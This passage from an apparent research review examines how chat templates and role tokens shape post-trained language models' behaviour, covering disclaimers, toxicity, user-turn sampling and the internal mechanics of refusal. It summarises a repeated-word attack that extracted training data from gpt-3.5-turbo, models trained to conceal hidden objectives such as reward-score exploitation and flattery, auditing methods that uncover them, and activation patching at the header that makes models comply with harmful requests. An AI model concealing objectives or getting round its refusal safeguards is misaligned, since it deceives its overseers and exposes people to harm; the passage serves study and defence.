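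The models also differed in how often they claimed to have feelings or experiences, for example by writing "I feel" or "I wonder". Base models did this in 5.5% of replies and instruct models in 1% with the template, so post-training seems to have suppressed it. Without the template, the instruct models did it in 15% of replies, which gives a carry-over ratio of about −2. Removing the template therefore raised their rate well above that of the base models instead of returning them to their pretrained behavior.

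The kind of prompt also made a large difference. Maczan had the judge score each reply from 0 to 2 on how strongly it referred to the model itself. Some prompts asked about the model directly, others were unusual, such as asking the model to explain itself to an alien species, and a third group let the model write anything.

| Prompts | Base, plain text | Instruct, plain text | Instruct, chat template | Approximate carry-over ratio |
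|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 | 0.47 |
| Unusual prompts | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 0.20 |
| Free choice | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

Without the template, nearly half of the effect of post-training survived when a prompt asked about the model, but almost none survived when the prompt gave no topic. This makes sense because nothing in plain text indicates that an AI is supposed to be writing unless the prompt brings it up. The carry-over ratio therefore depends on the prompts as well as the trait, and a low ratio may show only that the prompts gave the model little reason to display the trait.

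Maczan got three of the instruct models to produce disclaimers at least as often without the template as with it. He found a direction in their internal activations that was associated with disclaimers and added it while the models answered in plain text. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the disclaimer rate from 33% to 53%, compared with 52% in the template. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where even a random direction of the same size changed the rate by 25 points.

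### Variety, political answers and sycophancy

The chat template also makes a model's writing less varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five instruct models on nine tasks, including finishing stories and inventing news items, with the full template and with the bare instruction. The bare instruction gave more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons. When they asked for a random piece of news 1,024 times, most of the replies with the template were about science, while the replies to the bare instruction also covered sports, health and politics.

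Yun and colleagues also tested two intermediate formats, one that replaced the special tokens with meaningless ones and one that removed them but kept the words for "user" and "assistant". Both made the output only modestly more varied, so the conversational layout seems to be part of what cues the less varied output, even without the tokens from post-training. These tests compare formats within chat models, so they don't show how close the more varied output comes to that of a base model. Some of the extra variety could also come from the model understanding the task less well.

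For political opinions, it has been easier to compare base models with instruct models than to compare formats. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested base and instruct versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 on questions from American election surveys. The base models mostly came out near the political center, and the instruct models near the position of strong Democrats. This shows that post-training shifted the answers, but not whether the shift would persist without the templates. The study had to drop a fourth pair, Mistral Nemo, because the base version always chose the first answer.

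There seems to be no comparable test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Such a test would be worth running because sycophancy is a habit of the Assistant that developers would like to see disappear when the template is removed.

### An effect that carries over

At least one effect of post-training persists almost unchanged in both formats. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 real decisions people made in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. The base models predicted better, apparently because post-training pushes a model towards what people approve of and away from what they actually do.

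With each model in its usual format, the base models won 9.7 times as often as their post-trained partners (91% of comparisons). The ratio fell to 5.0 when both models received plain text (83%) and 5.3 when both received the chat template (84%). These figures count wins and don't measure effect sizes, so they can't be used to calculate how much of the effect carries over between formats. But the results were nearly the same whether both models received plain text or the template, so post-training changed how the network makes these predictions in general, not only within the template.

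The way Shapira and colleagues measured the trait probably made their results more consistent. They ended each prompt just before a decision, such as whether to accept or reject an offer, and read off the probabilities of the possible answers rather than letting the models write freely. They also excluded pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on those answers. Every prompt therefore gave a model an occasion to show the trait, and the model couldn't ramble, change the subject or misread the prompt as part of some other document. Tests of refusal allow all three, which may be part of why their results vary so much more.

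## What does a chat model write when the text is not a conversation?

When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 their unformatted request for a poem about cats, the model wrote a closing quotation mark, some closing brackets and a block of settings naming Python 3 as the programming language. A Jupyter notebook, a common type of file that stores code together with its results, ends this way.

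Continuing the request this way is reasonable, because programmers who work with language models keep sample prompts in their notebooks. Marks and colleagues say that, in their experience, a chat model's completions outside a conversation look very similar to a base model's. They give no figures, but other researchers have measured parts of the comparison in open models.

### How closely the text resembles a base model's

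Base models tend to write this kind of file. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) had three base models write from no prompt or from a single common word, then searched the training data for matches to their output. Most of the training text the models reproduced was licenses, code and templates that occur in the data many times. The closing lines of a notebook are similar boilerplate. However, the models copied much less when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, as the request for a poem was, so this tendency only partly explains the notebook.

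*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) makes a more direct comparison by measuring how well chat models and their base models predict documents that people wrote. It covers Llama 2 and OLMo, two older families of open models, and uses perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

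The chat models had higher perplexity than their base models on web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and news stories. They still did worse after the researchers trained both further on the same kinds of text. A chat model may therefore write text that reads like a base model's but still be measurably worse at predicting real documents.

The difference between chat and base models was much larger when the models continued their own writing. On human text, the chat models spread their probability over about as many tokens as the base models did. On their own text, the chat models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models gave it less than 0.7. A chat model's plain completion may therefore become less like a base model's as it gets longer, because the model is continuing more of its own text.

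*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) examines 256,000 completions from sixteen open models in the gpt-oss, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each completion began from one of 36 short openings that suggest no topic, such as "Actually," or "This article presents,". In a chat template, an opening like "Let's think step by step." often led the model to ask what the user wanted to think through. Without the template, the models wrote fiction, religious advice, exam questions and computer programs, among other things.

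The topics differed by model family. Programming and mathematics made up 52% of gpt-oss's completions, compared with 23% for Qwen and 20% for DeepSeek. Llama wrote more about literature, psychology and philosophy. A simple classifier could identify the family from a single completion 80% of the time.

Some of these differences probably come from post-training. One gpt-oss sample that Kwon and Zou print is an attempt at a competition programming problem, including an alternative approach and a plan. It reads like the private reasoning that gpt-oss produces before answering a question. But a model could also get a tendency to write about programming from its pretraining data, and the study doesn't include the base models that would help separate the two explanations.

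Traces of the Assistant are clearer in the 6.8% of samples where the model got stuck repeating a phrase. Some of these phrases were typical of a chatbot, such as "let me know" and "feel free to". Polite phrases like these appeared in about 28% of the repetitive samples from Qwen, 27% from gpt-oss, 15% from Llama and under 1% from DeepSeek. Emails and customer-service pages contain the same phrases, so a base model would presumably produce some of them too.

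Models sometimes answer a bare request instead of treating it as part of a file. Kwon and Zou also sent fourteen models the instruction "Write a metaphor about time." With the template, most replies described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the models still wrote metaphors, but they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. The small models that Budathoki and colleagues tested also answered some bare harmful requests, so they must have processed those as requests. The notebook is one possible result of leaving out the template, but it may not be the usual one.

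### A dangerous document

In another example from Marks and colleagues, a trained behavior persists outside the chat format. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a dangerous document with no dialogue. Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject immediately, whereas a model that simply predicts text would be likely to continue the document. They add that post-trained models in general are extremely resistant to writing certain kinds of very harmful content, even outside the Assistant's turns.

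In these two examples, helpfulness disappeared without the chat format, but avoidance of the most harmful content remained. If the examples are typical, some traits from post-training carry over to non-chat text much more than others, so a single carry-over ratio for all of them would be misleading.

Part of the contrast may arise because being helpful requires someone to help, and a notebook file has no such person. The missing poem is therefore weak evidence that Claude's helpfulness depends on the template. The dangerous document is a better test of the template's effect because the model can avoid dangerous content in any format.

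Post-training may not be the whole reason for the avoidance. Developers can remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, and a base model that had seen little of it might also change the subject. Marks and colleagues don't report how Sonnet 4.5's base model continued the document, although they did test that base model in a separate experiment on what Claude writes in the user's turn.

These examples come from the company that makes the models, which has published no rates for them. The company says "always" without giving the number of attempts, and the poem and document tests used two different models. Outsiders can't easily repeat either test on a hosted model.

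### Toxic text

The dangerous document is an extreme case, and a model might be much less careful with milder material. Toxic language, such as insults and obscenities, would be a good test because it is common in pretraining data and automatic tools can score it.

In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave base and instruct models the openings of sentences and scored how toxic the continuations were. Some openings came from a set designed to elicit toxic text and others from a non-toxic set. The table gives what they call the toxicity probability.

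| Model | Toxic openings, base | Toxic openings, instruct | Non-toxic openings, base | Non-toxic openings, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 62.79% | 20.33% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 79.26% | 21.67% | 4.67% |

This measure is probably the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation, which is how other studies define it. The paper describes it as an average toxicity score, but an average can't be higher than the maximum. For the base version of Llama with toxic openings, this measure is higher than the maximum toxicity score in the same results, which is 0.84 out of 1.

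On either reading, the instruct models were less toxic than their base models but still often continued a toxic opening with more toxic text. In one of the printed continuations, the model completes an insult and then declines to engage with that kind of language. It seems to have finished the sentence as a base model would and then switched to the Assistant's voice.

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they put the openings in the instruct models' chat templates. If they did, their results describe how these models behave in a conversation, not how they continue a plain document.

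In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test and reported how they used templates. They took web documents in 17 languages, cut each in half, and had 62 models continue from the first half. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity ranged from 0.078 for a Llama 2 chat model to 0.328 for Pythia-6.9B, a base model. They used the prompt template that each model's documentation required, so the chat models generally received the text inside a template, while the base models received it without one. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap is due to post-training and how much to the format.

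A better experiment would give a chat model and its base model the same unfinished documents as plain text, with content ranging from insults to the most serious material. It could show whether Sonnet 4.5's response to the dangerous document reflects general caution or is specific to a few topics. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on recent models.

### When the template is present but the Assistant disappears

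A chat model can stop writing as the Assistant even when the template is in place. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a user message that contained only a placeholder, a word in brackets that programmers use to mark where a prompt will go. The model closed a quotation and continued with many lines of a Python program that sends prompts to one of Anthropic's models, instead of asking what the user meant.

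They think this happened because Anthropic's standard format uses plain words as labels, and a program that calls Claude can contain the same labels with a placeholder between them. The string could therefore be either a conversation or code, and the model continued it as code.

A format with reserved tokens should be less prone to this confusion, but this single example doesn't show how often either kind of format fails.

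In an older case, the model stopped writing conversational text partway through its reply. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) investigated how much training data ChatGPT would reproduce. The researchers could give a base model a few words from the web and let it continue the text, but the chat format prevented this with ChatGPT because the model always began a new reply.

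They first asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, to write out some random words and continue from there. Only 0.02% of the tokens it generated were in passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in a large collection of web text. The figure for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably comparable OpenAI model that continues plain text, was about 0.85%.

The researchers then asked gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat a single word many times. It did so for a while, then began writing other text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was copied exactly from web pages, novels, poems and computer code. Copied text made up about 3% of tokens, 150 times as much as before. With $200 worth of queries, the researchers recovered over 10,000 different passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters long.

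Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem and waited 90 days before publishing. They knew of no other commercial model with the same weakness, so the exact result was shown for only one model from 2023.

Marks and colleagues interpret this as the Assistant breaking down and the network going back to generating plausible text in another voice. That fits the change in style but doesn't explain why gpt-3.5-turbo copied about three times as much as the plain-text model. A long run of one repeated word is very unusual text, and it may make memorized passages more likely than an ordinary prompt does.

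The experiment measured copying rather than refusal, so it doesn't show whether the model would have answered harmful requests in this state. But the copied passages included personal information about dozens of people. Post-training had made this material hard to obtain in an ordinary conversation but had not removed it from the network.

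## What does a chat model write in the user's turn?

A tester can see how much a model's behavior depends on the speaker's label alone by ending the prompt with the tokens that open a user's turn (the user header) and letting the model continue. In Qwen's format, the user header differs from the assistant header by only one word.

When a chat model writes the user's turn, habits tied to the Assistant's role token should disappear, while traits the model shows in every role should remain. Refusal is hard to test this way because users make requests and rarely decline them. Researchers have instead looked at whether the text sounds like a user and whether the Assistant's preferences and secrets appear in it.

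### Opening a conversation

At the start of a conversation, a chat model given the user header can write plausible user requests. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, gave two Llama-3-Instruct models only the template up to where the user's first message would begin. The models wrote about 4 million requests in total. More than half of those from the larger model asked for information, and others asked for creative writing, advice, plans or help with mathematics.

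The method works even if the developer masked users' messages during post-training. Xu and colleagues suggest that models keep an implicit memory of the requests they were trained to answer. Barbero, Gu and colleagues tested this idea on models with public training data in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). They had OLMo 2 13B write a million samples from the user header, then searched its post-training data for the example closest in meaning to each. Many samples were nearly identical to a training example except for a few numbers. In a smaller comparison, the average similarity to the closest example was 0.892 with the user header and 0.857 with only the document-boundary token.

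The result for reinforcement learning is more surprising, because that training scores only the replies. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a small model trained this way on mathematics, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Barbero and colleagues also found that training had raised the probability of some questions from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. Training on replies evidently changed what the model would write as the user, but they don't report the same measurement for questions left out of the training, so part of the increase could come from greater familiarity with mathematics questions in general.

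The user header therefore makes the model write as a different speaker, who resembles the typical author of a training prompt. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of Xu and colleagues' data as potentially harmful. This may be because the model's caution carried over into the user's turn, or because the training prompts were harmless. Testing a base model wouldn't easily show which explanation is right, because it has never learned the template.

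Xu and colleagues found that the models were less reliable in later turns, where they occasionally stopped writing as the user. This happened more with the smaller model, and the researchers added a system prompt to prevent it.

### Reacting to an answer

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, studied these later turns in eleven open models: eight sizes of Qwen3.5, two gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7. Each model answered questions from five benchmarks on school mathematics (GSM8K), expert-level science (two versions of GPQA) and following detailed instructions (IFEval and IFBench). The researchers then added a user header, and the same model wrote the next message.

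Another language model judged whether that message was a genuine reaction to the conversation, such as a correction or a request for a shorter answer. Its labels matched human labels in 90.5% of the cases that had both.

The main test used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely next token. The largest Qwen model solved 96.8% of the GSM8K problems, but only 0.8% of the user messages it wrote were genuine reactions. No Qwen model's rate of genuine reactions exceeded 1% on GSM8K, and most rates on the other benchmarks were also close to zero. The few exceptions included Qwen3.5-9B at 13.1% and one gpt-oss model at about 21%, both on the harder version of GPQA.

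Greedy decoding makes the models look less capable of this than they are. The software can instead pick tokens at random, giving token $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the model's score for that token and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the model's own probabilities, and as the temperature approaches 0, the choice becomes greedy. When Shekkizhar and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, Qwen3.5-27B went from 0% to 22% on GSM8K and from 1.5% to 35.9% on the harder GPQA questions.

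This is possible because there are many ways to react to an answer but only one way to repeat a question word for word. Suppose the first word of the question has a 40% chance of coming next and no other word has more than 5%. Greedy decoding would then always begin as if repeating the question, although 60% of random samples would begin differently.

The rate at a temperature of 1 is therefore a better measure of what the model tends to write as a user. At that temperature, only 22% of the 27B model's messages on GSM8K were genuine reactions. The rate didn't consistently increase with model size, as the 0.8B model reached 13.7% and the 9B model 7.7%. For gpt-oss-120b, it was still only 0.1%.

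The three families failed in different ways. The table gives the most common results across all five benchmarks.

| What the model wrote as the user | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier question again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's answer again, or more of it | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Plans for how to answer | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| Almost nothing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
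| A plausible reaction | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

The gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7 mostly kept writing as the assistant in the user's turn. In one example, gpt-oss-120b opened its private reasoning channel there and checked that the answer it had just given was in the required format. The role token marked the turn as the user's, so the token alone evidently isn't enough to stop a model from behaving as the assistant.

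Qwen's failure is harder to interpret. Assistants don't normally repeat the user's question, and base models often copy text from the prompt. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested no base models, so we can't tell whether post-training caused the copying. They also point out that a model trained mostly on single exchanges would learn to predict a new question in every user turn.

The benchmarks also gave the user little to react to, since most people would stop after getting a correct answer to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers cut off roughly the last quarter of each answer, GLM-4.7's rate of genuine reactions on GSM8K rose from 1% to 55%, and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0% to 24.2%. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 0%. But the smaller Qwen3.5-2B had a rate of 0% on GSM8K and 36.7% on a set of health conversations, even with greedy decoding. Those conversations had several turns, so the earlier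 messages may have helped by showing how the user wrote.

Shekkizhar and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 longer conversations, computing the loss only on the assistant's words. The model's rate of genuine user reactions on IFBench rose from 1% to 48%, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning on the quality of conversations raised the rate to 10% without reducing accuracy. The study was small and covered only one model, but it compared the same network before and after training. Its results show that what a model writes as the user can depend heavily on how it was trained to write as the assistant.

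### The coin-flip experiment

A message can sound like a user's and still reflect the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues tested for this with a message in which a person asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. In their main example, heads means calculating the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's population. The person flips the coin and begins to report the result, but the text stops just before "heads" or "tails". The user's turn is still open, so the model must write the person's next word.

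Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In Anthropic's earlier measurements of this model's task preferences, the dice problem was among its favorites and the poisoning program was among its least preferred. The model therefore usually wrote the coin result that the Assistant would have preferred.

A single example could be misleading, because "heads" might simply be the more common word in sentences about coins. Marks and colleagues therefore paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and wrote every pair both ways round, which gave 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 inputs. For each input they calculated

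$$\frac{P(\text{preferred result})}{P(\text{heads}) + P(\text{tails})}.$$

In the example, the figure is 88/89, or about 99%. A general habit of writing "heads" would raise it for half of the inputs and lower it for the other half, so it couldn't produce a consistent preference. Across the 50 inputs, Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially higher probabilities to the preferred results, while its base model typically gave each result about 50%.

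This is strong evidence that an effect of post-training carries over, because the base model didn't show the bias. If the bias came from patterns in the pretraining data, such as stories tending to end well or people seldom describing a coin flip that commits someone to a terrible task, the base model should have shown it too. Both models chose between the same two outcomes, so the difference has to come from post-training. As in the bargaining experiments, the model only has to choose between fixed answers, so rambling isn't a problem.

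It is less clear which trait carried over. In the printed example, the disliked task is also very harmful, so the model may have been avoiding a dangerous exchange, much as Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject when given the opening of a dangerous document. Testing pairs of harmless tasks, one liked and one disliked, would help distinguish preference from avoidance of danger. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the network may have learned that conversations usually go the way the Assistant would like, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other speakers.

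The result doesn't give a carry-over ratio either, because Marks and colleagues report no matching measurement in the Assistant's own turn.

### Secrets in the user's turn

Some trained behavior seems to weaken when the model writes as the user. For example, a developer might train a model to keep a secret by showing it conversations in which the Assistant declines to reveal the secret. The model may learn that the Assistant keeps the secret without learning that a user should.

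A group led by Samuel Marks introduced this idea as an auditing method in 2025, in a study of a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its replies were scored, and further training taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the objective. The teams had several tools, so this result doesn't show how much they learned from what the model wrote in the user's turn. Later studies measured the method separately.

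In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a secret word. Another followed an encoded instruction without revealing the instruction's content. A third gave advice that assumed the user was a man or a woman, but claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers then had each model complete a user's message and gave the result to a smaller model, which tried to guess the secret.

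The smaller model guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time, though it had five guesses at the instruction and a 50% chance of getting the gender right at random. So these facts were easy to recover from the user's turn despite the training to conceal them.

However, besides changing the role token, the researchers wrote the first words of the user's message, which invited the model to state the secret. Prefilling the assistant's turn in a similar way also worked more than 90% of the time, so the opening words may have mattered more than the speaker. In the gender test, users would also normally know their own gender, so the model could mention it in the user's turn even if it had been perfectly trained to keep it secret as the Assistant.

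The method worked much less well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed the English word, and it did better when they asked for the word in another language. A model can evidently learn to avoid a word in any speaker's turn, and can also learn to deny a fact only when writing as the Assistant.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring one country's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior at the end of each run. When the agent could use only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

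Letting the agent sample from the user's turn made almost no difference to its success rate. The rate rose to 53.2% when another model supplied 20 or 100 varied starting points at a time and the agent received all the results. With similar help, the rate was 58.0% for plain-text completion and 51.6% for prefilled assistant replies. Sampling from the user's turn was therefore useful, but so were the other two methods, and much of the improvement seems to have come from collecting many varied samples.

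Half of the models had learned their behavior from documents describing it and half from example conversations, and most of the improvement was in the models trained on documents. Among models trained on conversations and then penalized for confessing, no extra tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Those models are probably the closest to a real chat model with a concealed trait, since chat models also learn mainly from conversations.

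The user's turn was especially informative for models that had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this behavior through ordinary conversation. When it could see many samples from the user's turn, it discovered the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations. The models kept writing messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the models treated staff from different companies.

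The model trained on conversations had no direct training on the user messages, because the loss covered only the assistant's words. It still wrote user messages like the ones in its training data, as OLMo 2 did. These messages revealed the circumstances in which the hidden behavior appeared, without any confession from the model.

These audits are consistent with the coin-flip experiment, because a network can learn a preference that affects every speaker and also learn to conceal something only when the Assistant is asked about it. The audits also show why the absence of information from the Assistant's turn is poor evidence that the model doesn't contain it.

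### Asking a chat model to play a user

Researchers often need simulated users to test or train chatbots. The most common approach is to tell a chat model to play the user, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). This is the reverse of the user-header test, because the instructions describe a user but the model still writes in the assistant's turn.

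Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that chat models are poor at writing the user's turn. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small Llama models, all now old. In one test, the model played a user who had asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. The models often returned to the assistant's role and answered their own question. The rate ranged from about 20% of conversations for GPT-4o mini to about 61% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is the more capable assistant.

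The models also rarely ended a conversation when a real user would have. A detector of AI-written text rated their messages, on average, at most about 3% likely to be human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages. Naous and colleagues had told the models to write briefly, spread information over several turns and make occasional typing errors, but these instructions apparently did little to hide the Assistant's style.

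Naous and colleagues trained models specifically to write users' messages, using about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Their 8B model kept to the user's role in 94% of conversations, and the detector gave its messages an 80% chance of being human-written. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on mathematics and programming tasks when this model played the user, and 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user. A chat model playing the user can therefore make a chatbot look better than it is, by being unusually clear and cooperative.

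Post-training had mixed effects on how well models predicted real users' messages. Before any user training, the chat version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 26, compared with 98 for its base model. The chat model was much better at predicting users, even though chat models tend to be worse than base models at predicting ordinary documents. Some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the layout of a conversation.

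Experience with conversations helped the chat models predict users' messages at first. After training on those messages, however, the models that started from base versions did better than those that started from chat versions. Among the chat-based models, the 8B model ended up with a higher perplexity than the 1B model (27.25 compared with 18.45). Their earlier training as assistants seems to have made them harder to train to write like users. Naous and colleagues suggest that base models are neutral starting points that developers can train towards either role, while chat models start too far from how people write.

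*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* trained assistants by reinforcement learning against different simulated users, tested them with people, and found that the choice of simulator affected the resulting assistant. If the simulator is itself a chat model, the Assistant's habits can enter training through the user's turns.

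## What do the template tokens contribute to the decision to refuse?

A header's wording doesn't vary with the conversation, but changing its role token can make a model write a request instead of an answer. Experiments on the internals of open chat models suggest why these fixed tokens matter for refusal. Before replying, a model gathers a good deal of information about the request at the assistant header, and the first word of the reply depends heavily on that information. It is much less clear whether a model needs the header to refuse.

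### How information reaches the header

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates it in a series of layers. Most of the work in a layer treats each token separately. Attention is the exception, because it copies information from one token to another. Each layer has many attention heads, and the output of a head at token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

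The value $v_j$ is the information that the head can copy from token $j$, and the attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much of it the head copies. The weights for each token $i$ add up to 1. The network then processes the outputs of all the heads and adds the result to the activation at token $i$.

The sum stops at token $i$, so the activations at the header tokens can reflect the whole request, while the activation at "cake" in "How do I make a cake without eggs?" can't reflect "without eggs". The model computes the first word of its reply from the activation at the last header token, so anything that affects whether this word is "Sorry" must have reached that token.

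The same would be true of any token in the last position, including a question mark if there were no template. The role of the other header tokens is less obvious. Llama 3's header has five tokens. The model could copy information to the last one directly from the request or from the other four, where it may already have processed the request.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, had a direction in its activations that largely controlled refusal. Researchers usually find such a direction by subtracting one average from another:

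$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x),$$

where $R$ is a set of prompts that the model refuses, $N$ is a set that it answers, and $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token. Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

The researchers measured the direction at the header, the template tokens after the request. But they erased or added it at every token, so the experiment shows that the direction matters without showing where the model uses it. Later studies also measure at the header. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last for Llama-3.1-8B, which is the end-of-turn token where Llama's header begins. Such a measurement can't show whether the same information is also present earlier.

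Treating refusal as a single direction in the model's activations is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons and those made because the model lacked an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Adding any of these directions to the activations had a similar effect on how often the model refused, which may be why one direction seemed sufficient.

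### Attention moves towards the header

Leong and colleagues studied the header in six chat models: two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens. For every attention head, they added up the attention weights from the last header token to the request and, separately, to the header, then compared these sums between the harmful and harmless cases.

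When the request was harmful, some attention heads gave much more weight to the header and less to the request. For example, one head in Llama-3-8B normally attended to a concrete noun in the request, such as "tea", but attended to the word "assistant" in the header when the request was harmful.

Only a minority of heads showed a large shift. The two halves of the result are also not independent, because a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head that attends less to the request must attend more to something else. Attention weights show where a head copies information from, but finding out whether that information affects the reply requires changing it.

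### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state during one run with the corresponding part from another run. If the output changes, the replaced part carried information that affected it. Leong and colleagues measure the change as an indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(r = r_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

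In this formula, $r$ is the part of the network to replace, not the refusal direction. The clean input is the harmful request, and $r_{\text{patch}}$ is the value that $r$ takes when the model processes the harmless one. The "do" means the researchers set $r$ to this value directly, without changing the input. The function $m$ is a compliance score, which is higher when the final activation is more like those that harmless requests produce. The indirect effect is the score with the replacement minus the score without it.

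To compare models, Leong and colleagues divide the indirect effect by the gap between the two original requests' scores. Suppose a harmful request scores 0 and its harmless partner scores 10. If replacing some values raises the harmful request's score to 7, the normalized effect is 0.7, so those values account for 70% of the difference.

The researchers replaced the values $v_j$ at either the request's tokens or the header's, leaving out the last header token because the score comes directly from it. They started with the heads that mattered most and gradually added others. Replacing the header's values in a few heads raised the compliance score substantially. Replacing the request's values in those heads had little effect, and in most models it still had a much smaller effect than replacing the header's values even when many more heads were included.

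They conclude that these models base their first decision about safety mainly on information gathered at the header. This fairly describes the last step of the computation, but the comparison is uneven because the experiment changes what the last token can copy from the request, while the other header tokens keep whatever they copied from the harmful request earlier.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let $c$ be a copy of $q$ that the model has stored at the header. Suppose the compliance score is

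$$m = 10 - q - 9c.$$

A harmful request scores 0 and a harmless one scores 10. Replacing the request's values sets $q$ to 0 but leaves $c$ at 1, so the score rises only to 1. Replacing the header's values does the reverse and raises the score to 9. The header then seems nine times as important, although it only holds a copy of what the model worked out from the request. Real models may do more than copy at the header, but this experiment can't show how much more.

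### Patching during the reply

A compliance score is only an indirect measure of behavior, so Leong and colleagues also had the models write full replies to harmful requests from HarmBench. As the models generated each word, the researchers replaced the header values in some attention heads with those from a harmless request, leaving the text of the harmful request unchanged.

The models complied far more often. The attack success rate (ASR) was similar to or higher than that of three established attacks that change the prompt. The two Llama 3 models had resisted those attacks fairly well but were much more vulnerable to the replacement. Leong and colleagues suggest that what looks like stronger safety training may sometimes be a heavier reliance on the header. The replacement requires control over the network's internals, so a customer couldn't do it to a hosted model.

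Ordinary attacks also seem to affect the template tokens. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers checked the activations at each header token for signs of a harmful request. When an attack failed, these signs were weak in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle ones, especially from the word "assistant" onward, but they rose only a little when an attack succeeded. This is a correlation in one model, but it fits the patching results.

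### Restoring the signal later in the reply

If the first decision depends on the header, an attack that gets past the header may meet no further resistance. Leong and colleagues tried to fix this by having the model check for harm as it writes. They took the direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests at the header and tested whether it could also recognize harmful replies. In Llama-3-8B, the direction from the middle layers stayed fairly accurate over the first 50 tokens of a reply.

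The repair measures each new activation $x$ along this direction $d$. If the result exceeds a threshold, it strengthens the signal:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d \quad \text{if } x \cdot d > \lambda.$$

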